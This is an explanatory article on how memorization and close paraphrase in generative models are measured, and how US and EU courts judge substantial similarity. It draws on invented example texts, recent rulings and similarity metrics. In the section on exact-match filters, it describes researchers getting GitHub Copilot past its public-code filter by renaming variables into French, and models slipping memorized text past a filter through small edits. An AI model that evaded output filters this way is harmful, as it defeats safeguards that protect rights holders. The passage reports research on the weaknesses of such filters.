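# Measuring non-literal memorization and close paraphrase in generative models

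## What non-literal reproduction is

Generative models are programs that produce text, music or pictures after training on very large collections of existing works. Non-literal reproduction occurs when a model's output repeats the plot, characters, melody or style of an existing work without copying any long stretch of it word for word or note for note. Copyright law can cover this kind of resemblance too, but it is much harder to measure than copied wording, which a plain text search can find.

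A source work is the existing text, song or picture that someone compares with a model's output. To see the range of non-literal reproduction, suppose the source work is a published story that begins with this short, invented passage:

> Osgood sold his brother's horse on a Tuesday, for eleven pounds and a ham. By Thursday the horse had walked home. Osgood sold it again, to a worse man, for less, and ate the ham standing up. On Saturday it was his brother who came up the lane, and the horse was not with him.

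A model that outputs these 55 words unchanged has reproduced them verbatim. The usual test checks for an unbroken run of identical text, and it finds a match here. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the standard minimum as 50 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), or roughly 37 words, because shorter runs can occur by coincidence.

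A near-verbatim output differs by a few insertions, deletions or substitutions:

> Osgood sold his brother's horse on a Monday, for eleven pounds and a ham. By Thursday the horse had walked back home. Osgood sold it again, to a worse man, for less, and ate the ham standing. On Saturday his brother came up the lane without the horse.

The edited passage keeps 53 of the original 55 words in order, and any reader would recognize it as the same text. But the three small edits cut the longest unbroken run of matching words to the 18 in the last sentence, so the test doesn't flag the passage.

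A close paraphrase keeps the content and its order, sentence by sentence, and changes the words:

> One Tuesday Osgood let his brother's mare go for a ham and eleven pounds in cash. Two days later she had found her own way back. He passed her on to a second, shadier buyer at a lower price and finished the meat without sitting down. That weekend the brother turned up on the path, alone.

Every detail is still in its place, down to the ham, though the two texts nowhere share three words in a row. Again there is no match. The next version keeps only the plot:

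> Nobody in the village would say who had bought the donkey first, though everyone knew it belonged to Wim's sister. Wim had sold it twice in one week, because the first buyer could not keep it from wandering home, but the second buyer could. His sister came to the gate on foot.

The names, the animal and the order of telling have all changed. A chain of events survives: a man sells an animal that belongs to his brother or sister, it walks home, he sells it again, and the owner arrives without it. The test finds nothing here either, nor in a last version that keeps the style and drops the plot:

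> Hester married the surveyor in March, for his boots and a view of the canal. By April the boots had worn through. She wore them anyway, with newspaper in them, to a better dance, and told no one about the view. In June the canal went, and the surveyor did not notice.

Nothing that happened to Osgood happens to Hester. The short dated sentences and the bargain struck in odd goods have carried over.

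So the exact-match test treats the last four versions the same as unrelated text. Lowering the minimum to five words in a row would let it catch the near-verbatim version, but it would still miss the other three and would begin to flag coincidental matches. Cooper gives the example of "two cups on the table", which a good model of English might produce whether or not it had stored the phrase from a particular book.

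Plagiarism researchers had already developed similar scales. *On the Perception of Plagiarism in Academia* (2021) reports an existing typology that sorts cases by what the plagiarist preserves: characters, syntax, meaning or ideas. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) distinguishes verbatim, paraphrase and idea plagiarism, and describes the last as hard to detect automatically because so little of the source's vocabulary or sentence structure remains. None of these three types covers the Hester passage, which takes no idea from the source.

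### How a model comes to produce such text

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) outlines how generative models are trained. A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Developers repeatedly run examples through the network, measure how well it does, and shift the weights slightly to improve the result. They aim for generalization, which means learning patterns that also hold outside the training examples.

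A language model is trained on texts cut into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt (the text that a user supplies), the trained model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the step repeats. In sampling, the rule draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), the word "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another. In greedy decoding, the rule always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output every time, at least in principle. Picture and music generators have other architectures, but they also learn their weights from existing works.

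The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of tokens y₁ to yₙ after a prompt p:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it produces the full run in about 60 of every 100 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it does so about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, which is why a long verbatim run is so hard to attribute to chance. The same arithmetic makes non-literal memorization hard to detect. Suppose training has fixed Osgood's story in the weights but not its sentences. The probability is then spread over an enormous number of possible retellings, each very unlikely, so the probability of the original wording is close to zero.

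An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a token, a sentence, a song or a picture. Similar items have embeddings that lie close together, so the distance between two embeddings can show that the first and third Osgood passages are related although they have few words in common. It is much less certain that this distance would also pick out Wim and his donkey.

### Memorization, reproduction and copying

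Memorization is a model's ability to produce something close to a source work because that work, or copies of it, was in its training data. Reproduction is similarity between an output and a source work, whatever the cause. Copying is the legal concept, which requires the similarity to come from the source work.

The technical literature mostly uses a stricter sense of memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) say in *The Files Are in the Computer* that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They call it regurgitation when a model outputs such a copy, and extraction when the user intended it to. Lemley and Cooper report an extreme case in which Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, given a snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, generated the entire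 book with a 99.2% match to the original.

Their counterexample matters more for non-literal reproduction. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama's training data, but the same procedure produced no near-verbatim text from it. The model wrote a different continuation, in which the narrator introduced himself as James Stark, known as Sandman Slim. Both names come from the novel, and neither was in the prompt. By the strict definition, this experiment extracted nothing, although the model plainly reproduced details from the book.

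A model can memorize text without reproducing it. The prompts people have tried may fail to bring the text out, or the company running the model may filter it out before it reaches the user.

A model can just as easily reproduce text it has not memorized. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In a subtler case from *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method to search for a short prompt that would make a model output a chosen sentence. They got Llama 2 13B to output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended.

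Copying in the legal sense requires some similarity that can be traced to the source, but it does not require memorization. If a user pastes the Osgood passage into a prompt and asks for a reworded version, the output derives from the source work even if the model never stored a line of it. Copying can also occur without anything that an exact-match test would detect. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town. The character is recognizable, but no training image shows that scene, so they do not count the pictures as memorization, though they allow that the likeness may matter for copyright. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) use cases like this one to argue that memorization, as machine-learning researchers study it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement.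 The two papers conflict less on non-literal reproduction than their titles suggest, because both leave recognizable characters outside the strict definition of memorization. They disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it.

### The four parts of a measurement

Anyone measuring reproduction has to choose how to elicit the outputs, which source works to compare them with, how to score the similarity, and how to turn the score into a decision. Cooper and colleagues divide extraction tests more finely, into model, decoding rule, choice of prompts, score and verification. The first three make up elicitation.

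The way outputs are elicited can determine the result. If a prompt asks for a story about a man who sells his brother's horse twice, finding that plot in the output is not evidence that the model had stored it. The number of attempts also matters. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over outputs that repeated its articles, OpenAI objected to how the outputs were elicited, suggesting that the newspaper had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts.

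Choosing source works is also hard because outside researchers often do not know what a model's training data contained. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built to study memorization, avoids this problem by adding known text to the training data. It takes pairs of paraphrases, such as two wordings of one headline, and adds one of each pair, chosen at random. Researchers can then check whether a model favors the wording it was trained on or has kept only the content that both versions share.

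Scores range from the length of the longest shared run of text to the distance between embeddings. Some studies use a model judge, a language model prompted to rate how similar two works are. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) argues that common measures, including counts of shared word sequences and embedding similarity, capture literal correspondence but are poor at detecting parallels of structure or style. The Osgood passages are consistent with this criticism, at least for scores that count words.

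A pair usually counts as a match if its measured similarity is above a threshold. The threshold may be a length, like the 50 tokens above, or a point on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the 0.8 that Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) set for continuations of novels in *CopyBench*. No such number is a legal standard. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that one US court found the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright, while another denied protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

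All four choices depend on who is measuring. Developers want to know what ordinary users will see, and whether to filter outputs or retrain the model. Rights holders need evidence about their own works and may try many prompts to get it. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, and Cooper wrote his critique because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking him about one study's measurements. Courts have to judge such evidence, as a Munich court did in November 2025 when it held that song lyrics in ChatGPT's output infringed copyright. Researchers mostly want to learn what models store, and artificial prompts may work well for that.

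### Plagiarism and infringement

Some of these methods come from plagiarism detection, but plagiarism is a different wrong from copyright infringement. The research-misconduct regulation of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) defines plagiarism as appropriating "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words, without giving appropriate credit". Infringement is copying protected expression without permission. The US Copyright Act does not protect any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however an author words it, so using someone's ideas or processes without credit can be plagiarism without being infringement.

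Plagiarism and copyright infringement can each occur without the other. BYU's *Plagiarism and Copyright Infringement* points out that plagiarism extends to works in the public domain, whose copyright has run out. In an example from Library Journal's *Telling the Difference*, someone who changes the title and names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and presents the result as their own work commits plagiarism but does not infringe copyright. Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that a writer who copies long passages and credits the author may infringe without plagiarizing.

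A score built to detect either plagiarism or infringement can therefore mislead when someone uses it to judge the other. A plagiarism detector that flags the Wim passage for its borrowed idea may be correct if the writer gave no credit. The same flag does not establish infringement, which in the United States depends on substantial similarity, a standard for how much protected expression two works share. The detector's score does not show whether the double sale of the horse is a bare idea or part of the story's expression.

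## How courts decide whether two works are too similar

A US court would first ask whether the second writer had used the story at all, and only then whether the double sale of Osgood's horse was an idea or expression. Judge Sidney Stein, who sits on a federal trial court in New York, sets out the two requirements in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), an early ruling on summaries written by chatbots. The copyright owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work, and that the copying was unlawful because the result is substantially similar to the work's protected parts. Each requirement involves a different kind of similarity.

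### Copying, and copying too much

Copyright owners can rarely prove copying directly. They usually show that the defendant had access to the work and point to resemblances that are hard to explain without copying, which lawyers call probative similarity. Even resemblances in material that copyright doesn't protect can count. If two maps show the same nonexistent street, one mapmaker almost certainly copied the other, even though a street name is too short for copyright to cover. In *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 suit over Cole Porter's songs, the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court for New York) let experts help decide whether Porter had copied, but left the question of whether he had taken too much to ordinary listeners.

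A human defendant had access to a work if they had a reasonable chance of seeing or hearing it. *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), a review of the previous year by the law firm Debevoise, notes that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has tightened what plaintiffs must allege about access in the age of social-media algorithms. For a model, access can come from the training data. According to *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, authors suing OpenAI met the copying requirement at the opening stage of the case by alleging that the company had access to their books and that ChatGPT based its outputs on them.

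The Ninth Circuit used to require less similarity when a plaintiff had strong proof that the defendant had access to the work. It dropped that rule in a 2020 music case. If the rule still applied, the owners of nearly every work on the public internet might have needed to show less similarity when suing a developer that trained on most of it.

Evidence of memorization mainly helps show whether copying took place. A long verbatim passage nearly proves it, but a retold plot is weaker evidence. Even when it is clear that a plot was copied, the court still has to decide how much of it belonged to the author.

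### The ladder of abstractions

The classic case on taking too much from another work is *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play in which a Jewish man's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic man's daughter. Universal later made *The Cohens and the Kellys*, a film in which a Jewish family's daughter secretly marries an Irish family's son. In both, the fathers quarrel, at least one grandchild is born, and the families reconcile. Judge Learned Hand was willing to assume that Universal took its subject from the play, but he still ruled for Universal.

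Hand reasoned that copyright has to reach beyond the exact text, or a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. But as one leaves out more and more of the incident, a play fits more and more general descriptions, and eventually the description is only an idea. Lawyers now call this the ladder of abstractions. For Osgood's story it might run like this, from the bottom rung up:

1. The 55 words themselves.
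2. Osgood sells his brother's horse on a Tuesday for eleven pounds and a ham, it is home by Thursday, he sells it again for less, and so on through every detail.
3. A man sells a relative's animal twice, because it walks home the first time, and the owner turns up without it.
4. A man makes money from something that is not his.
5. Greed divides a family.

The close paraphrase in the previous section keeps everything on the second rung, and the story of Wim's donkey keeps everything on the third. Anyone may use what is on the fifth. Hand declined to say in general where protection stops, writing that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." In the case before him, the quarrel, the marriage and the reconciliation were above that boundary, so they were not protected.

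Hand treated characters the same way. The less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it, so Nichols could not own the figure of a quarrelsome Jewish or Irish father. He also complained that expert witnesses had made the trial record too long, and hoped that courts would exclude them from such cases in future. Any metric for non-literal reproduction has to compare works at some level of abstraction. Word counts are at the lowest level, while one-sentence plot summaries are so abstract that comparing them would match Nichols's play with Universal's film.

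### The American tests

The United States has no single national test for substantial similarity. The standard test in New York is the ordinary observer test, in which a court asks whether an average lay person would overlook the differences between two works and conclude that one came from the other. This wording mixes the two requirements, because the court decides whether a defendant copied too much by asking whether a lay person would think there was copying.

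When a work contains material that nobody owns, as most do, the Second Circuit uses the more discerning observer test, which counts only similarity between the protectible elements. *Boisson v. Banian* (2001), which Stein cites for this test, was about quilts showing the letters of the alphabet. A quilter can own a particular choice and arrangement of colors and shapes around the letters, but not the alphabet itself. Removing unprotected elements before comparing two works is called filtration.

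Filtration also removes *scènes à faire*, the stock elements that a subject or genre practically requires. In *Williams v. Crichton* (1996), an author of children's books about a dinosaur park sued over *Jurassic Park*. Both works had electrified fences, automated tours and uniformed workers, but the Second Circuit held that these follow from the idea of a zoo for dinosaurs. It then compared how the two authors had developed that idea through theme, characters, plot, sequence, pace and setting, and found no infringement.

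The Ninth Circuit divides the decision between judge and jury using two tests, and the plaintiff has to win on both. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific features, which for stories include plot, dialogue, mood and the sequence of events. Experts may testify, and the judge filters out unprotected elements. If the remaining similarities are too slight, the case ends there. Otherwise the jury applies the intrinsic test, deciding whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works similar in their total concept and feel.

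A jury's answer to the intrinsic test is hard to check, which is one reason some judges dislike the test. Debevoise reports that in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a suit against the tattoo artist Kat Von D, the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury verdict for her, but separate concurring opinions sharply questioned the test. The firm saw this as a sign that a larger panel of the court might reconsider the test.

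The most systematic method comes from software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a programmer who had moved from one company to the other took source code along, and about 30% of the first version of Altai's program came from it. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite the copied parts without seeing the code. The Second Circuit had to decide whether the rewritten version, which shared structure but no copied code, still infringed. It proceeded in three steps:

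1. **Abstraction.** The court breaks the program down into levels, from single instructions up to its overall purpose.
2. **Filtration.** At each level it removes what efficiency dictates, what outside constraints such as compatibility require, and what is already in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It asks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important that part is to the whole program.

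Little was left after filtration, and the rewritten version did not infringe. The court also allowed judges to rely on experts, because a lay observer can judge little about the structure of a program. Of the American tests, this one looks most like a procedure a computer could follow. But the test does not determine what counts as an idea or a convention, so a person must decide that during the filtration step.

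### An example on which two tests disagree

Suppose a published story opens like this:

> Rain fell on the detective's office. At midnight a woman in black came in, put a roll of cash on the desk and asked him to find her husband. He poured two whiskeys and said he worked alone. By morning he had found the husband across the street, in another detective's office, paying to have her found.

A model with access to the story produces this:

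> The rain had not let up when she walked into the detective's office, a little after midnight, in a black dress. She laid the money on his desk before she said that her husband was missing. "I work alone," he told her, and poured them each a bourbon. By morning he had found the husband in the river.

The owner of the story has a good case under the ordinary observer test. The second passage repeats nearly everything in the first, in nearly the same order, so a lay reader might well conclude that it is a rewording.

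A more discerning observer has to set aside whatever is common in detective fiction, which here means the rain, the midnight visitor in black, the missing husband, the cash, the drinks and the loner behind the desk. Only one element remains, the couple who have each hired a detective to find the other, and the second passage leaves it out. There is probably no infringement under this test. The owner could reply that courts protect an original arrangement of stock elements, but this arrangement is itself close to a stock one.

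A writer could instead take only the detective story's ending, and write about two brothers after a war who are each paying a clerk to trace the other. An ordinary observer would see no resemblance between the two stories. A court that first filtered out unprotected elements would have only the ending left to compare, and would then have to decide whether it was more than an idea.

Most similarity scores do not filter out unprotected elements. The distance between two embeddings, for instance, depends on everything in both passages, including stock elements, so it is closer to the ordinary observer test than to the stricter test.

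### Thin and thick protection

How much similarity a court requires depends on how much of the source work survives filtration. Haviv and colleagues describe a spectrum from thin to thick protection. Works dominated by facts, functions or conventions, such as news articles and standard product photographs, get thin protection, which covers only literal or near-identical copying. Works full of free choices, such as novels with well-developed characters, get thick protection. A defendant can infringe these without repeating a sentence, by reproducing distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure. Artistic style on its own counts as an idea and gets no protection.

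The amount of protection a work gets can change over time. Courts filter out unprotected elements as of the time of the alleged infringement, so an element that has become an industry standard by then may lose protection. A character can gain protection as its author develops it over many stories. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) is a weaker example of lost protection than Haviv and colleagues suggest. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected the widely adopted Java declarations, and it let Google reuse them as fair use.

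The same similarity score can therefore mean different things for different works. Two product photographs may score high only because the bottles in them have the same shape, while a novel that copies another's plot may score lower.

### The European test

Under EU law, courts start with the parts of a work instead of the whole. *Infopaq* (2009) concerned a Danish company that stored and printed 11-word extracts from newspaper articles. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that an extract this short can be a partial reproduction if its words express the author's own intellectual creation. The 50-token minimum in the usual memorization test is more than three times as long as these extracts.

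In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this approach to furniture in the joined cases *Mio* and *konektra*. A Swedish manufacturer had accused a retailer of imitating its dining tables, and a Swiss one had accused an online shop of selling an identical shelving system. National courts asked whether infringement requires that creative elements reappear recognizably, or whether the same overall impression is enough. The Court required recognizable reproduction of creative elements, according to its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). The release calls the same overall visual impression irrelevant, while the law firm De Bandt describes it slightly more mildly as not sufficient. Comparing overall impressions belongs to design law, a separate form of protection.

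On either reading, a similarity score for the whole work does not measure what a court has to decide. Two tables can look alike because both are plain, and a text that is mostly new can infringe through one recognizable passage. The detective passages would probably get the same result as under the more discerning observer test, because the second passage lacks the only clearly creative element in the first.

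The Court also held that a work's degree of originality is irrelevant to infringement, which is hard to reconcile with the American idea of thin protection. A US court may require a copy to be nearly identical before finding that it infringes a plain product photograph. Under *Mio/konektra*, the photograph gets the same kind of protection as any other work, though it has fewer creative elements to reproduce.

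The Court did not specify who must be able to recognize an element. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a commentary on the case, criticizes this omission. It also objects that the Court took the criterion from a ruling on sound recordings, which are protected even if they are not original. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, points out that an interior designer, a lay person and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would recognize different things. She expects the test to cause even more trouble with AI outputs. A researcher who uses a model to judge whether an element is recognizable is therefore relying on an observer that the Court neither approved nor ruled out.

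Independent creation remains a defense in the EU, as it is in the US. But according to the press release, the mere possibility of a similar creation does not justify refusing protection, and a court must determine whether an independent creation actually exists. By that reasoning, a developer could not defend an output just by showing that a model might have produced it without the source work.

The first known German application gives little guidance on more distant resemblances. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster Before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* reports a December 2025 default judgment against a Chinese company selling nearly identical replicas of the guitar.

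### Rulings on AI summaries

US judges have mostly refused to treat every output of a model as a copy of its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued that they did not need to show that any output resembled their books, because Meta had copied the whole books for training. Baker Botts' *New Court Orders Reshape AI Copyright Issues* reports that the judge rejected this argument. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, found that judges still required substantial similarity in May 2026. Cases are harder when the output restates a work without repeating its sentences.

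In April 2025, Stein dismissed one such claim. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, had objected to detailed summaries of its articles in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, most of them bulleted lists. Stein compared the summaries with the articles and found that no reasonable jury could consider them substantially similar. The summaries arranged the facts differently and differed from the articles in phrasing, sentence structure, tone and length.

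The precedent he relied on, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), limits that reasoning. Most of the English abstracts of Japanese news articles in that case infringed because they were close translations that followed the originals point by point. So a close paraphrase of a news story can infringe even when a summary of the same story does not.

In October 2025, the same judge, Stein, let a claim over novels go ahead. The plaintiffs' examples included a ChatGPT summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. Stein wrote that a more discerning observer could easily find the summary substantially similar to the novel, since it conveyed the book's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". He expressed no view on fair use, according to Loeb & Loeb. He did not go through every output. Chat GPT Is Eating the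 World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* quotes him as saying that most of the others were much less detailed than his two examples, and that some plausible examples were enough.

Stein distinguished the news summaries, reasoning that they repeated only unprotected elements and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. Those stylistic and structural differences explain little, because a short summary of a novel also differs from it in length and sentence structure. The rulings differ because of the material being summarized. Investigative reporters discover facts, which copyright leaves others free to restate. Martin invented the execution of Ned Stark, so a list of the novel's plot points repeats events he created.

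The law professor Matthew Sag thinks the October ruling goes much too far. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag (2025) calls it an attack on the distinction between idea and expression in fiction. The summary was about 580 words, for a 694-page novel. Wikipedia's plot summary is about 800 words and covers the same main events, so it would also be suspect by Stein's reasoning. Sag adds that the precedents Stein cited involved far more extensive borrowing, including a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, which quotes Sag at length, goes further and says the ruling would effectively outlaw many book reports.

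Techdirt overstates the ruling. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the case can proceed, so Stein did not find that the summary infringed. Sag's comparison with Wikipedia is harder to answer. If a 580-word summary can be enough to send a case to a jury, Stein has drawn Hand's line at quite a high level of abstraction, and his opinion doesn't indicate how much shorter or vaguer a summary would have to be to fall outside it.

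Two weeks later, another judge of the same court issued a third decision. About 14 publishers, including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic*, had sued Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and submitted 75 examples of outputs. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim over summaries, arguing that its model had put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences", but she refused. Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) explains that some of the outputs allegedly copied whole paragraphs verbatim, and that the publishers said others closely followed the language and structure of their articles. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), McMahon agreed that copyright does not protect facts, but noted that a compilation of facts can be original enough to protect.

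Cohere's defeat is consistent with Stein's April ruling, although both cases involved news, because Stein considered bulleted lists while McMahon considered texts that allegedly tracked the articles' own wording and order. But it counts against the view that thin protection means only verbatim copying of news can infringe. A test for news summaries would therefore need to measure how closely an output follows the source's phrasing and arrangement, while a test for novels would need to measure how much of the invented plot and character an output repeats.

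Later rulings have not settled where either line falls. In *In re OpenAI*, a December 2025 decision on the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit, Stein (2025) did not need to compare texts because OpenAI did not challenge the claim that its outputs infringed. On a related claim, OpenAI objected that only the publisher's own lawyers or experts had got ChatGPT to produce copies. Stein answered that their success was enough at that stage because it made it plausible that other users had received such outputs too. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. In November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and experts, and the motions were still pending.

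### Memorization tests against the legal standard

Haviv and colleagues use the spectrum of protection to explain when a memorization test is informative about infringement. A search for long verbatim runs detects roughly what a court would require if the work is thinly protected. The same search would miss a retold plot or a new picture of a known character, which could infringe a thickly protected work.

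They argue that in other cases memorization tests overstate the risk. Researchers have extracted phone numbers, which copyright does not cover, and stock pictures such as the blank mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts. A model may reproduce these because they are so common. The position paper has no new experiments, so it shows that both kinds of error occur but not how often.

In place of a memorization score, they propose asking of each output:

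- whether it is substantially similar to protected expression;
- whether the similarity is literal or non-literal;
- whether it persists across different prompts;
- whether a similar output would arise without access to the source work.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose definition of memorization appeared in the previous section, disagree and hold that memorization has direct legal significance. US law defines a copy as a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary with a machine. They argue that a model is such an object if a user can extract a near-exact copy of a book from it, regardless of its ordinary outputs. On this view, extraction reveals a copy that training has already made, however much effort the extraction took.

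Haviv and colleagues reply that people who try to extract text from a model, unlike people who open a PDF, bring knowledge of their own, for example when they prompt it with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to get more of the book. Haviv and colleagues also suggest that a deleted file that an expert can piece together from traces is not obviously still a copy, and neither is an encrypted file if nobody has the key.

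This reply is not a very convincing account of the evidence from long verbatim passages, because an ordinary excerpt used as a prompt does not contain the text that follows it. The analogies are more convincing on the separate question of whether the stored information is legally a copy. The point about prior knowledge is also much stronger for non-literal reproduction, where the prompt may already supply much of the plot.

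## Measuring near-verbatim text and close paraphrase

Exact-match tests can't distinguish a lightly edited passage from unrelated text, so researchers use measures of partial overlap, most of which are older than today's language models. These measures work well when most of the wording survives, but they can rank a thoroughly reworded text below a sentence unrelated to the source.

### Counting shared words

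Suppose the source work contains this invented sentence:

> The ferryman kept her letters in a biscuit tin under his bed.

The next three sentences are a near copy, a close paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in that order:

> The ferryman kept her letters in an old biscuit tin under his bed.

> The boatman stored her notes inside a cookie box beneath his mattress.

> The dentist kept her parrot in a spare room under his office.

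The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

n-gram overlap = (n-grams of the output that also occur in the source) / (all n-grams of the output)

The near copy has 12 two-word runs, and 9 of them occur in the source, so its overlap is 0.75.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other, with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. A program then fills in the rest step by step:

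D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if word i of the first text is the same as word j of the second, and 1 if it isn't. The near copy changes "a" to "an" and adds "old", so its distance is 2.

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers first used to grade automatic summaries, turns its length into a score between 0 and 1. For an output of m words and a source of n words:

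precision = LCS / m, recall = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

The near copy keeps 11 of the source's 12 words in order and is 13 words long, which gives 22/25, or 0.88.

| Compared with the source | Two-word overlap | Edit distance | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 0.75 | 2 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Close paraphrase | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
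| Unrelated sentence | 0.27 | 5 | 7 | 0.58 |

The sentence about the dentist's parrot is closer to the source than the paraphrase is on every measure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the parrot sentence has the same grammatical structure as the source and most unrelated sentences don't. But the only words the paraphrase shares with the source are "the", "her", "a" and "his", which appear in almost any English story.

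One remedy is to require matching words to be close together. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, compared chatbots' answers with 40 popular books and tolerated a changed word only if the two words before it matched. This prevents scattered function words from adding up to a long match. But the rule is strict enough that it would break the near copy in two, because "an old" puts two new words in a row. Mueller and colleagues counted only matches longer than 160 characters, a limit they borrowed from a German law on user-uploaded content.

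Researchers still use ROUGE-L as evidence that a model has not memorized a text. The developers of the Apertus language models inserted literary passages into the training data, some of them 128 times. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the models' continuations scored no higher on ROUGE-L for these passages than for passages that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the models did not memorize the wording, but a model that had learned to paraphrase the passages could have had the same scores.

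### What slips past an exact-match filter

In 2022 the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) easily got around it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Copilot stopped before completing a famous function from the video game Quake when they gave it the opening, but it wrote out the rest with French variable names when they changed the names in the prompt to French. Sometimes Copilot's output got past the filter even when the prompt was unchanged, because its capitalization or spacing differed from the original.

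Copilot's training data and filter were secret, so the researchers built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. Each time the model was about to add a token, the filter checked whether that token would complete a 10-token run that was common in the training data. If so, the model had to choose another. The filter made the outputs less similar to the training text overall, but some memorized passages still appeared with about one token in ten changed. The models misspelled a word, altered the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued with the original text.

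To count such cases, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation. It combines the n-gram overlaps p₁ to p₄, for runs of one to four words, with a factor b that penalizes outputs shorter than the source:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

They called a passage approximately memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. When no filter was applied, they found up to twice as many memorized passages with this definition as with exact matching. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples and warned that it could both overcount and undercount what a person would recognize as a copy. The same edits also lower the score of a short text more than that of a long one. The near copy of the ferryman sentence scores only 0.67, whereas the same two edits in a 50-word passage would leave a score of about 0.93.

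The threshold is still used, but without the caveats. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) keeps it at 0.75 and adds a check against a reference model that had not had the same training. A function counts only if the trained model reproduces it and the reference model does not. Only 0.5% of functions met this criterion. The reference model could reproduce many of the others, probably because they were boilerplate or because it had seen nearly identical code elsewhere.

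### The probability of a near copy

All these scores require generated output. With greedy decoding, a passage counts as not memorized even if the model gives another wording only a slightly higher probability. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring the probability of the passage instead. The tester gives the model the first part of a training text and calculates the probability of the true continuation, token by token. This takes one pass through the model, without generating any text.

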